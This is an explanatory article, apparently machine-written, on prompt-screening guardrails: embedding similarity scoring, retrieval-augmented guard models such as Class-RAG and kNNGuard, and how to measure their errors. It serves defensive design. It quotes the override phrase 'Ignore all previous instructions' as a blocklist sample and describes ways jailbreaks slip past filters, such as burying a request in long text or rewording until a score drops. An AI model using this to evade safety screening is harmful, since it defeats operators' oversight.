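# Screening unsafe user prompts with embedding similarity or with retrieved examples

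## Two ways to use stored texts when screening a prompt

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that allows, blocks or redirects a prompt before the model answers it, or a reply before the user sees it. The model that replies to the user is the answering model. Developers train answering models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts whose wording gets around that training. A guardrail adds a second barrier without changing the answering model's weights, so an operator can use one with another company's model.

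In *SoK*, a survey of such defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the guardrail as a function that returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user gets a stock refusal. An attack on the whole system therefore succeeds only if the guardrail allows the prompt and the answering model then produces something harmful. Some guardrails inspect the model's internal state or its finished reply, but Wang and colleagues call the check on the prompt the first line of defence. A blocked prompt uses none of the answering model's computing time, and the verdict does not have to wait for a reply. However, this check uses only the request, and Wang and colleagues mention that it can miss prompts made with DrAttack, a jailbreak method that hides a harmful request among harmless-looking parts.

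*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a model with and without a gate that scored each prompt for harmfulness and blocked the high scorers. Without the gate, the model answered 349 of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a common test set, and 178 of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, which also includes safe prompts that sound unsafe. With the gate, those counts fell to 2 and 15. The gate also blocked 24 of XSTest's safe prompts. The model on its own was recorded as refusing at most three of those, and one of the three was a counting error, since the model had answered the prompt. The gate had somewhat more room to help here than it would with a model that refused more harmful prompts on its own.

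A guardrail can screen prompts with a guard model, a language model that its developers have trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. It can also compare each new prompt with a reference library, a store of guideline texts or labelled example prompts. A library is appealing because an operator can change it quickly. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Class-RAG*, a paper from Meta, that a new library entry takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining a model takes days to weeks. Entries can also read more like lines from a policy document than like user prompts. For example, Kong's *Only deny messages about a specific topic*, a set-up guide from a company that sells software for routing traffic to language models, includes the stored text "Hacking techniques or penetration testing without authorization".

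### Four texts about bank codes

Two stored texts and two new prompts will serve as examples throughout. The stored ones are:

- U, unsafe: "Write a text that gets people to send me their bank codes"
- S, safe: "How can I spot a text that asks for my bank codes?"

The new prompts are:

- P1, unsafe: "I need a message in a grandson's voice that will make an old woman read out her login digits"
- P2, safe: "My mother got a text requesting her bank codes. Is it a scam?"

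P1 has the same purpose as U but shares no important words with it. P2 repeats "text" and "bank codes" from U but has the opposite purpose. A keyword filter that blocks any prompt containing "bank codes" would wrongly block P2 and wrongly allow P1. Embeddings are an attempt to compare meanings instead of words.

### From text to similarity

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The encoder in *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) has 33 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a chatbot, and produces 384 numbers per text. According to the paper, it computes a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), averages those vectors, and divides the average by its own length, which gives every embedding a length of 1.

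Think of each embedding as an arrow in a space with 384 dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the two arrows point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96.

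When both vectors have length 1, the denominator is 1, so cosine similarity equals their dot product. In the example, scaling the arrows to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* states that the company's embeddings have length 1 by default, and that ranking texts by cosine similarity or by straight-line distance therefore gives the same order. The order is the same because, for vectors of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2(u · v), so a higher cosine always means a shorter distance.

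Two systems may rank matches in the same order but score them on different scales. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, the manual for one commercial guardrail, shows a match with a score of 0.12, which is a distance, so lower means closer. If that distance is one minus the cosine, 0.12 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.88. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rescales the cosine to run from 0 to 1, which turns a cosine of 0.5 into a score of 0.75. An operator who copies a cut-off from one system to another without converting it can block nearly everything or nearly nothing.

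Nearest-neighbour search finds the stored texts closest to a new prompt. For a prompt embedding q and library embeddings x₁ to x_N, all of length 1, the k nearest texts are those with the k largest dot products q · xᵢ. The simplest method computes all N dot products and sorts them. For 7,050 stored prompts, the size of the main library in *Class-RAG*, and embeddings of 384 numbers, that takes about 2.7 million multiplications, which a modern processor handles easily. Large libraries need approximate search, which organises the embeddings in advance so that each query is compared with only some of them, but sometimes misses a true neighbour.

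*The Faiss library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used search package, splits the accuracy of the end result into how well the search finds the true neighbours and how well distance tracks what the user cares about. For screening prompts, the search is the easy part. A general-purpose encoder is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, and U and S are both about texts that ask for bank codes. This training doesn't require the encoder to separate a fraudster's prompt from one written by someone trying to avoid fraud, so even a perfect search can return a neighbour with the wrong label.

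### Who gives the verdict

The two designs share their first two steps and part ways after them. A similarity guardrail works like this:

1. Embed the new prompt, using the same encoder that embedded the library.
2. Find the nearest stored texts.
3. Compute a score from their similarities, and block the prompt if the score reaches a set value, the threshold.

A retrieval-augmented guardrail works like this:

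1. Embed the new prompt, using the same encoder that embedded the library.
2. Find the nearest stored texts.
3. Put those texts, with any labels, and the new prompt before a guard model.
4. Block the prompt if the guard model's verdict is "unsafe".

A similarity guardrail classifies a prompt directly from its similarity to stored texts. A retrieval-augmented guardrail uses similarity only to choose which stored texts to show a language model, which then classifies the prompt.

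*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) gives about the smallest working version of the similarity score, a short script that embeds a prompt and computes its cosine similarity to a handful of known jailbreaks. WSO2's commercial *Semantic Prompt Guard* adds a threshold, 0.65 by default, and blocks any prompt whose cosine similarity to a denied phrase is at or above it. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which moderates posts on the Chinese platform RedNotes, uses a more elaborate rule in which each stored case has its own threshold and the cases that pass it vote. A trained model condenses each post before it is embedded, but no language model is used after the search.

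*Class-RAG* uses the retrieval-augmented design. It retrieves the two safe and two unsafe examples nearest to the prompt, and a fine-tuned language model uses them to classify the prompt. Choi's group add a step in which a language model filters out retrieved entries that do not apply and passes the rest to the guard model. A prompt that fails the screening never reaches the answering model.

With U and S in the library, the similarity guardrail scores P2 against each, and both scores will probably be high. Whatever rule the third step uses to combine them, it lacks the information that the writer is the target of the scam, which a guard model gets by reading the prompt itself. If P1's embedding is far from U, the similarity guardrail lets P1 through, and no later step can catch it. The retrieval-augmented guardrail may fetch four useless examples in that case, but its guard model still reads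 P1 and can draw on whatever it learned in training about people who impersonate grandsons.

That argument favours the guard model only as far as one trusts its judgment. Lu's group objects that a language model can give different verdicts on the same borderline text when asked twice, while a stored threshold always gives the same one. The Meta paper adds that its classifier may be open to prompt injection, where the model follows instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. A dot product can't be instructed this way, although a user can reword a prompt until its score drops. Running a second language model on every prompt also takes time and money.

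The two designs are less distinct in practice than in the two lists. *Class-RAG* uses the probability that the guard model assigns to the word "unsafe", so its operator also has to set a threshold, but on the model's output rather than on the similarity.

A related method, retrieved guidance, needs no separate guard model. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the nearest stored examples, each a harmful request with a safe response, into the answering model's context before the user's prompt. The model then refuses or answers as usual, guided by the examples. This method never blocks a prompt before it reaches the answering model, and it relies entirely on that model following the examples.

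Ahmed's group take a related but different approach, training classifiers on embeddings. Most of these classifiers do not use the training prompts after training, but their k-nearest-neighbours classifier looks up the five closest training prompts, so it is in effect a similarity guardrail.

### Counting the errors

A guardrail can fail by letting an unsafe prompt through or by blocking a safe one. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts it blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe prompts it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe. Unlike the other two, it depends on how common unsafe prompts are.

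Suppose a guardrail has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. On a test set of 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts, it blocks 450 unsafe prompts and 25 safe ones, so its precision, the share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, is 95%. If only 20 of the 1,000 prompts are unsafe, which is closer to what an ordinary service might see, the same guardrail blocks 18 unsafe prompts and 49 safe ones, and its precision drops to 27%.

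All three figures also change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, Ahmed's nearest-neighbour classifier had a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 86.0%, while Ahmed's logistic regression, on the same embeddings, had 93.6% and 94.7%. It is hard to tell from a single threshold whether one of these is the better detector or just more cautious, so researchers also use two measures that cover every threshold.

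AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The nearest-neighbour classifier had an AUROC of 0.969 and the logistic regression 0.984. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Guessing gets an AUPRC equal to the share of unsafe prompts, which is 0.02 in the example with 20 unsafe prompts in 1,000. *Class-RAG* uses AUPRC because it focuses on the unsafe class, which suits data where the two classes differ in size.

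Papers in this field do not always use these terms the same way. In work on vector search, "recall" means the share of true neighbours that an approximate search finds. "Attack success rate" usually covers the guardrail and the answering model together, so the model's own refusals lower it. The least consistent term is F1, a single number meant to balance the two kinds of error. Ahmed's group use the standard version, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, while Choi's group use the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of benign prompts admitted. On the 1,000 prompts above, the guardrail with 90% recall and 5% false alarms has an F1 of 0.41 by the first definition and 0.92 by the second.

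## Building a guardrail that decides by similarity score

To build a similarity guardrail, an operator picks an encoder, a reference library, a scoring rule and a threshold, and decides what happens to a prompt whose score reaches the threshold. None of this requires training a model. The scoring rule deserves the most thought because it combines many similarities into one number, and two sensible rules can lead to opposite decisions on the same prompt.

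### Encoding the library and the prompt

The operator runs each library text through the encoder once and stores the embedding with the text and its label. An operator who switches encoders has to embed the whole library again, because embeddings from different encoders can't be compared.

Pingua, Murmu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs*, built an early guardrail of this kind, called Prompt-G. They put 666 jailbreak prompts in one store and 390 harmful questions in another, and searched both by cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). They tested it by combining each of 75 jailbreak texts with four questions, and reported that attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model succeeded 2.08% of the time with Prompt-G. That figure counts only attacks, so a filter that blocked every prompt, including safe ones, would score even better.

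Prompt-G's encoder encodes only the first 384 tokens of a text, about 280 words. If a user puts a harmful request after a long story, the embedding may cover only the story. Even within the limit, an embedding combines everything in the text, so a short harmful request inside a long harmless passage changes it only slightly.

For this reason, the gateway in API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, a commercial product manual, scores each user message separately rather than the whole conversation at once. It starts with the newest message and by default stops after eight, so any older ones go unchecked. WSO2 lets the operator specify which field of the request holds the prompt. If the operator leaves that setting blank, the guard treats the entire request as one text, which in a typical chat request would include the operator's own instructions and the earlier messages.

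### Four scoring rules

In the formulas below, q is the embedding of the new prompt, the uᵢ are the embeddings of the unsafe texts in the library, and the sⱼ are the embeddings of the safe texts. All the embeddings have length 1.

**Highest similarity.** The score is the prompt's similarity to the closest unsafe text:

score(q) = maxᵢ cos(q, uᵢ)

One close match is enough to block a prompt, even if all the other unsafe texts are far away. Adding an unsafe text can therefore raise a prompt's score but never lower it. As the library grows, a fixed threshold blocks more unsafe prompts and more safe ones.

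**Similarity to a class average.** The average of a class's embeddings is its centroid. For m unsafe texts:

c = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ) / m

score(q) = cos(q, c)

A guardrail that compares each prompt with the centroid of a library of unsafe examples needs one comparison per prompt, whatever the size of the library. This works best when the examples form a single cluster. If half the library is about phishing and half about explosives, the centroid lies somewhere between the two and may be close to neither.

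An operator can also average the embeddings of acceptable texts and block any prompt too far from that average. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation in Export Control*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) did this for a Japanese chatbot about export rules. They averaged 86 on-topic questions and refused any question whose similarity to the average fell below a threshold. Off-topic questions differ from on-topic ones in subject matter, which is what an encoder captures best.

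The same method works poorly for safety. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) scored chatbot responses, not prompts, by their similarity to the average safe response. On two human-labelled datasets with safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, the AUROC ranged from 0.457 to 0.545 across four encoders, close to chance. On a third dataset, labelled by a jury of language models, it ranged from 0.358 to 0.405, so unsafe responses usually resembled the safe average more than safe responses did.

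For example, suppose the first entry of each embedding represents topic and the second represents safety. Suppose also that the average safe text is (0.6, 0.2) and the average unsafe text is (0.8, −0.1), because the unsafe texts stick more closely to the topic. The dot product of the safe average with itself is 0.40, and with the unsafe average it is 0.46. So on average, unsafe texts score as more similar to safe texts than other safe texts do. Kadadekar proves the general point that safe examples alone can't determine whether safe or unsafe texts will score higher.

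The fix is to subtract the unsafe average from the safe one and score each prompt by its dot product with the result. In the example, the subtraction gives (−0.2, 0.3), and the safe average now correctly scores higher than the unsafe one, at −0.06 against −0.19. The difference between these two scores always equals the squared distance between the averages, so the safe average never scores lower than the unsafe one. With this change, the AUROC on the human-labelled data rose to between 0.588 and 0.738, which is better than guessing but still weak for a guardrail.

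**Distance-weighted vote.** This rule finds the k nearest stored texts, safe or unsafe, and lets each vote for its own label, with closer texts counting for more. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, gives a version that weights each vote by the inverse of the distance. For a stored text xᵢ with distance dᵢ = 1 − cos(q, xᵢ), and with yᵢ = 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe:

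score(q) = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ), summed over the k nearest texts

The result ranges from 0 (all the neighbours are safe) to 1 (all are unsafe). A prompt that exactly matches a stored text has a distance of 0 to it, so the software has to add a small constant or handle that case separately.

**Nearest unsafe minus nearest safe.** The difference rule subtracts the best safe match from the best unsafe match:

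score(q) = maxᵢ cos(q, uᵢ) − maxⱼ cos(q, sⱼ)

A positive score means the prompt is closer to an unsafe example than to any safe one. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a paper on software that directs prompts to different language models, uses this rule to detect jailbreaks.

### The bank codes example, with scores

Suppose an encoder gives the two prompts about bank codes the similarities below. These numbers are invented. The vote uses k = 2, so it includes the whole library.

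| Prompt | Similarity to U (unsafe text) | Similarity to S (safe text) | Difference | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, grandson's message (unsafe) | 0.62 | 0.55 | +0.07 | 0.54 |
| P2, mother's text (safe) | 0.79 | 0.88 | −0.09 | 0.36 |

P2 is more similar to U than P1 is, so any similarity threshold low enough to block P1 (0.62 or lower) also blocks P2. A threshold between 0.62 and 0.79 is worse, because it allows the scammer's prompt and blocks the worried relative's. Averaging the texts in each class doesn't change these results, because each class has only one text and its centroid is that text.

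The difference rule with a threshold of 0 and the vote with a threshold of 0.5 each classify both prompts correctly. P1's distances to U and S are 0.38 and 0.45, which give weights of 2.63 and 2.22, so its vote score is 2.63 / 4.85 = 0.54. P2's distances are 0.21 and 0.12, which give weights of 4.76 and 8.33, so its score is 0.36.

A prompt's similarity to U reflects both its topic, bank codes, and its purpose, getting hold of someone else's. S has the same topic but a different purpose, so subtracting the prompt's similarity to S cancels much of the topic's effect. This only works when the library has safe texts on the same subjects as its unsafe ones. If S were "What's the weather today?" and P2 had a similarity of 0.20 to it, the difference would be 0.79 − 0.20 = +0.59, and the guardrail would block P2 with high confidence.

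The difference between the two classes' scores also doesn't show how close a prompt is to either class. A prompt about gardening that scores 0.12 with U and 0.05 with S has the same difference as P1, +0.07, although it is close to neither text. The vote has this problem too, since it always finds k nearest texts, however far away they are. An operator can guard against it by blocking a prompt only if the difference is above the threshold and the prompt's similarity to some unsafe text is above a minimum such as 0.5.

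Subtraction also corrects for the general level of similarity that each encoder produces. The *vLLM Semantic Router* paper says this makes the threshold robust across encoders, which is only partly true. If one encoder scores every pair of texts 0.3 higher than another, subtraction removes the 0.3. But if one encoder spreads its scores over a range twice as wide, the differences also double, and a threshold tuned for one will be wrong for the other.

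### How existing tools score and block

WSO2's guard accepts a list of allowed phrases as well as denied ones, with a separate threshold that also defaults to 0.65. Allowed phrases work differently from the safe texts in the difference rule. Once an operator has entered any, the guard blocks every prompt that isn't close enough to at least one of them. It can still block a prompt that passes this check if the prompt is too close to a denied phrase. WSO2's example is a coding assistant with four allowed phrases, including "debug this function", and a threshold of 0.60. An allowed list suits a service with a narrow purpose, because a general chatbot would need allowed phrases for everything its users might ask.

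When WSO2's guard blocks a prompt, it returns a short message giving the reason, such as "Prompt did not match any allowed phrases." The operator can have it add the matched phrase and the score, which helps with tuning. These details are best hidden from users, since an attacker could use the score to see whether a rewording is working.

*Guardrails*, a manual from the AI monitoring company Arize, describes a guard that stores only unsafe examples, ten by default. It blocks a message if the cosine distance to any stored piece of text is 0.2 or less (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In the manual, the guard splits the stored examples into pieces, but in an Arize blog post co-written by John Gilhuly, it splits each incoming prompt and compares every piece with the examples. Of the two methods, splitting the prompt would catch a known jailbreak pasted into a longer message.

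Arize tested the guard on 656 jailbreak prompts and 2,000 ordinary ones. It blocked 86.43% of the jailbreaks (about 567) and 13.95% of the ordinary prompts (about 279), so roughly a third of the blocked prompts were harmless. The ordinary prompts were role-play requests that resemble jailbreaks, which made the test harder. However, the guard's default examples come from the same public collection as the test prompts, which made the test easier. The 86% therefore measures how well the guard recognises prompts similar to its stored examples, and new kinds of jailbreak would probably get past it more often.

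After a block, Arize's guard can either return a fixed reply or prompt the language model again, which takes longer. The log of each block shows the closest stored text and its distance, which is 0.15 in Arize's example.

vLLM Semantic Router's *Jailbreak 防护* (the title means "jailbreak protection") is a manual page with a sample set-up for the difference rule. The unsafe list has five phrases, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", and the safe list has five everyday requests, such as "Help me write a professional email". Everyday requests are a reasonable contrast here, because this check looks for the wording of jailbreaks and not for harmful topics. The default threshold is a difference of 0.10. The manual suggests 0.05 for catching subtler attacks at the price of more false alarms, and 0.20 for the reverse.

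The router can also score every user message in a conversation and use the highest score. Its developers intend this to catch attackers who work towards a harmful request over many harmless-looking messages. But several mildly suspicious messages don't add up to a higher score, so the conversation passes the threshold only if a single message does. The rule helps when an earlier message was plainly suspicious and the latest one is not.

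Applying each tool's default threshold to the invented scores gives the following verdicts:

| Tool and library | P1 (unsafe) | P2 (safe) |
|---|---|---|
| WSO2, U denied | allowed | blocked |
| WSO2, U denied and S allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Arize, U stored | allowed | allowed |
| vLLM Semantic Router, U unsafe and S safe | allowed | allowed |

None of the four defaults gets both prompts right. Arize's guard narrowly allows P2, at a distance of 0.21. The router would get both right with its threshold at 0.05. The table doesn't rank the tools, because real encoders would produce other numbers and each tool's developers presumably chose their default with a particular encoder in mind. It does show that an operator can't rely on a default without first testing it on labelled prompts.

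### kNNGuard: voting on a model's internal activations

Because embeddings often miss a prompt's purpose, *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) keeps the nearest-neighbour vote but adds a second source of vectors. These are a language model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in a prompt. kNNGuard compares the activations for a new prompt with those for stored prompts. The language model doesn't write a verdict, and its weights don't change.

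The library, which the developers call a bank, has 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts for one domain. "Unsafe" can also mean off-topic, for instance in a medical chatbot. Ronchetti sets out the calculation:

1. Put an instruction before each prompt that tells the language model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic. Record the activations at the last token, by which point the model has read everything, in nine evenly spaced layers.
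2. Standardise each number by subtracting its mean over the bank and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a few numbers that are large for every prompt would dominate the cosine.
3. In each layer, take the distance-weighted vote of the 13 nearest stored prompts.
4. Average the nine votes, giving more weight to layers that separate the two classes well.
5. Take the same vote on ordinary embeddings of the prompts, made by a small sentence encoder.
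6. Combine the activation score and the embedding score.

The layer weights in step 4 come from a ratio, J, computed for each layer. The numerator is the squared distance between the layer's average safe and average unsafe activations, and the denominator measures how widely the prompts of each class scatter around their own average. A layer's weight is exp(J) divided by the sum of exp(J) over all nine layers, so the weights depend only on the bank.

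In step 6, kNNGuard treats a score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence. If one score's confidence exceeds the other's by more than 0.1, kNNGuard uses only that score. Otherwise it averages the two, weighted by confidence. For example, with invented numbers, an activation score of 0.90 and an embedding score of 0.40 have confidences of 0.40 and 0.10, so the result is 0.90. Scores of 0.70 and 0.35 have confidences of 0.20 and 0.15, so kNNGuard averages them, and the result is (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.35) / 0.35 = 0.55.

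Mindgard, the security company that developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University, published results by domain in its article *kNNGuard* (2026). The six domains were code instructions, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection. kNNGuard had an average F1 of 87.4% and took about 47 milliseconds per prompt. Its false alarm rate and its share of missed unsafe prompts added up to 26.3%. NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Topic Guard, a language model fine-tuned to keep chatbots on topic, had an F1 of 82.7% and took 126 milliseconds. Nemotron Safety Guard, fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, had an F1 of 79.2% and took 454.6 milliseconds.

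kNNGuard's F1 varies widely between domains. It was 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, with at most 0.9% false alarms. If 87.4% is a plain average of the six domains, the other three, which cover safety and attacks, average only about 77%. A guardrail that blocks everything gets 67% on a test set that is half unsafe. Mindgard also scored the rival guardrails only on the domains they suit, and notes that the results are therefore not fully comparable. The lead over Safety Guard in particular may come largely from the coding and medical domains, which Safety Guard wasn't tested on.

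Ronchetti's separate tests support the same conclusion. On short prompts from Aegis 2.0, a dataset of harmful content, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.810 with one 4-billion-parameter language model and 0.746 with another, compared with 0.777 and 0.706 for the activation score alone. The combined score did worse on long prompts. kNNGuard is very good at telling topics apart but much less good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though activations were meant to help with that.

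Its clearest advantage is that an operator can change it quickly. Mindgard built the 100-prompt bank in 7.95 seconds. With 13,854 prompts, building the bank took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same language model with LoRA, which saves time by training only a small set of added weights, took 6.97 hours.

### Where a trained classifier takes over

The logistic regression that Ahmed and colleagues trained on embeddings multiplies each number in a prompt's embedding by a learned weight and adds up the results. A comparison of class averages looks much the same. If c₁ is the unsafe average and c₀ the safe one, then

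q · c₁ − q · c₀ = q · (c₁ − c₀)

which is also a weighted sum of the numbers in q. When a prompt arrives, the two methods do identical arithmetic. They differ in where the weights come from. With class averages, the weights follow directly from the stored texts. In a logistic regression, an optimiser adjusts them to reduce the errors on labelled examples. From that point on, the score no longer measures closeness to any stored text or average, and the guardrail is a trained classifier instead of a similarity guardrail. kNNGuard falls on the similarity side of this line, because a formula sets its layer weights.

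When a nearest-neighbour rule wrongly blocks a prompt, an operator can look up the stored text that caused the block and delete it. A trained classifier has no such entry, so the operator has to change the training examples and refit the weights. Refitting a few hundred weights takes far less time than fine-tuning a guard model, but it is harder to predict which other decisions will change.

Training usually improves accuracy on data like the training data. On one of the human-labelled datasets in Kadadekar's tests, a logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.632 to 0.695, compared with 0.588 to 0.622 for the difference of averages on the same embeddings. On the other dataset, the ranges were 0.733 to 0.843 and 0.668 to 0.738. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, compared similar methods on the hidden activations of nine language models, using prompts from seven safety benchmarks. Trained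 boundaries had an average AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for class averages, though even the class-average version used a small logistic regression to combine the layers. When Sim and Park held a benchmark out of training, class averages separated safe from unsafe prompts more reliably than trained boundaries on the hardest benchmarks.

Rzepka's group used their export-control questions to compare the centroid filter more directly with a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. They tried to fool both by putting export-control terms in front of off-topic questions. With their strongest encoder and 336 test questions, the centroid filter refused every question that had five added terms, while the support vector machine refused 51%. With each of the other four encoders, the support vector machine refused more, in one case 68% against the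 centroid filter's 9%. The choice of encoder mattered more than the choice between similarity and training. Rzepka's group measured only how often each filter refused off-topic questions, so their results don't show how many genuine export questions the centroid filter would have refused.

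## Building a guardrail that shows retrieved examples to a model

A retrieval-augmented guardrail keeps an editable library of examples, unlike a trained classifier, and uses a guard model to judge each prompt. *Class-RAG*, by Chen and colleagues at Meta, describes this design in full. Its guard model is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. The results show how the design behaves, but a newer guard model would probably score differently on the same tests.

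### The library and its explanations

Class-RAG's main library holds 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts from CoPro, a dataset of prompts for image generators. CoPro's training set has 61,128 prompts, each tied to a concept. Chen's group selected the library's prompts with k-means, which groups nearby points into a chosen number of clusters. For each concept, they made seven clusters of safe prompts and seven of unsafe ones, and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster.

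Each entry has four parts: the prompt, its label, its embedding and a written explanation of the label. A larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote the explanations. It received the prompt, a category of harm and the label, and had to justify the label in at most 50 words. Because it already had the label, it would have justified a wrong one too. In one of the paper's sample inputs, a sentence about a surgeon's steady hand is labeled "unsafe" because it might glorify self-harm, while a nearly identical sentence about a surgeon's confident hand is labeled "safe" because it describes surgery neutrally. In another sample, the explanation is only an error message, "fail to query metagen". An operator who generates explanations this way should read them before adding them to the library.

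The encoder is DRAGON RoBERTa, which has one half for search queries and one for the documents to search. Class-RAG uses the document half, which makes sense because a new prompt and a stored prompt are the same kind of text. The search ranks entries by straight-line distance. Chen's group also tried embeddings from WPIE, a small Meta model pre-trained on content moderation data. WPIE did slightly worse, with an average AUPRC of 0.912 on CoPro's plain and disguised test prompts, compared with 0.938 for DRAGON.

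### What the guard model receives for P1 and P2

Class-RAG puts the four entries it retrieves into a fixed template. The template opens with an instruction to check the user's text against the reference examples. The two unsafe examples come next, then the two safe ones, each with its label and explanation. The user's text follows, and the template ends with an instruction to put "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of the answer. The template leaves out the similarity scores.

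Suppose the library holds U, S and some other texts about fraud and families. The guard model might then receive these examples, all invented for illustration:

| Place in the template | For P1 (grandson's message) | For P2 (mother's text) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe example 1 | "Write a letter that makes a lonely widow trust me with her savings" | U |
| Unsafe example 2 | U | "Write a text that looks as if a bank's fraud team sent it" |
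| Safe example 1 | "Write a birthday message from a grandson to his grandmother" | S |
| Safe example 2 | "Help my grandmother reset her online banking password" | "What should my father do after reading his card number to a caller?" |

The explanation with U might be "The user wants a message that tricks people into giving up their bank codes", and the one with S might be "The user wants to recognise a scam". The guard model can match P2's purpose to S's explanation. P1 is harder because it involves a grandson and a message, like the harmless birthday request. The letter to the widow helps because it uses the same kind of deception, but only if the library contains something like it and the search finds it.

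The template always holds two unsafe and two safe examples, even when the user asks about the weather. Counting the labels would always give a tie, so the guard model has to use the examples' content.

Suppose the first token of the guard model's answer is "unsafe" with probability 0.94 for P1 and 0.06 for P2. Any threshold between them blocks P1 and allows P2. No threshold on similarity to U did that in the earlier example.

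Chen's group fine-tuned the guard model to work with this template. For each CoPro training prompt, they retrieved four examples and had the 70-billion-parameter model write a justification of at most 70 words that cited one or more of them. The guard model learned to write the verdict first, then the citation, then the justification. Class-RAG reverses the more common order of reasoning before answering so that the guard model can stop after one token, which keeps the response time down. As a result, the model can't reason before it gives a verdict. An operator investigating a block can let the model continue writing, but the justification comes after the decision and may not be what caused it. Training took a single pass through the data and less than 3.5 GPU-hours.

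### Adding examples without retraining

Retrieval could hardly improve results on CoPro's own test prompts, because a comparison model without it already had an AUPRC of 1.000, the same as Class-RAG. The comparison used the same Llama 3 model as Class-RAG, fine-tuned with a list of seven harm categories in place of the examples. Chen's group also disguised the prompts in eight ways, such as changing the case, inserting spaces or punctuation, adding typos and swapping letters for similar-looking characters. Class-RAG had an average AUPRC of 0.938 over the plain and disguised versions, and the comparison model had 0.908.

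The more informative tests used two other sets of image-generator prompts, I2P++ and UD. I2P++ combines unsafe prompts with photo captions from COCO, all of which Chen's group assumed were safe. With only the CoPro library, Class-RAG had an AUPRC of 0.229 on I2P++, lower than the 0.361 of WPIE's own safety score, which uses no retrieval. Chen's group then added 1,691 examples to the library, 991 safe and 700 unsafe, from parts of I2P++ and UD that they had kept separate from the test prompts. Without any change to the guard model's weights, AUPRC rose to 0.791 on I2P++ and from 0.917 to 0.985 on UD, which resembles CoPro more closely.

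They repeated the test with smaller sets of added examples. The figures below are averages over the plain prompts and the eight disguises, with four examples in the template:

| Examples added to the library | AUPRC on I2P++ | AUPRC on UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

One table in the paper gives the bottom-row average for I2P++ as 0.912. This is a misprint, since the nine figures average about 0.677, which is also the number in the text. The first 212 examples account for 60% of the total gain on I2P++. Chen's group made the smaller sets by clustering the full one again, so these 212 were a representative selection, and 212 random examples might have helped less.

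Next they kept the full library and changed how many examples the guard model received, always half safe and half unsafe:

| Examples in the template | AUPRC on I2P++ | AUPRC on UD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303 | 0.932 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.965 |
| 4 | 0.677 | 0.974 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.978 |
| 8 | 0.721 | 0.980 |

Showing the guard model two examples, one safe and one unsafe, brings most of the improvement, and going from six to eight adds almost nothing. Expanding the library improves the guardrail with fewer computing resources than showing more examples, because each extra example lengthens the guard model's input for every prompt, while a larger library mostly needs more storage.

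These results may not carry over to a chatbot. The prompts describe pictures, so they are mostly short scene descriptions, not requests for advice or instructions. All of them are in English. The disguises change characters but not wording, so they don't test a prompt like P1, which expresses a harmful purpose in new words.

A bigger gap in the tests is that Chen's group didn't run a plain nearest-neighbour vote on the same library. The added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts, and in I2P++ every safe prompt was a photo caption. Photo captions probably read differently from prompts typed into an image generator, so a similarity search could tell the two classes apart by style alone. A vote might therefore have gained a great deal from the new examples too. The jump from 0.229 to 0.791 shows that a library can improve a guardrail quickly, but it doesn't show how much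 of the improvement needed a language model.

### Flipping the labels

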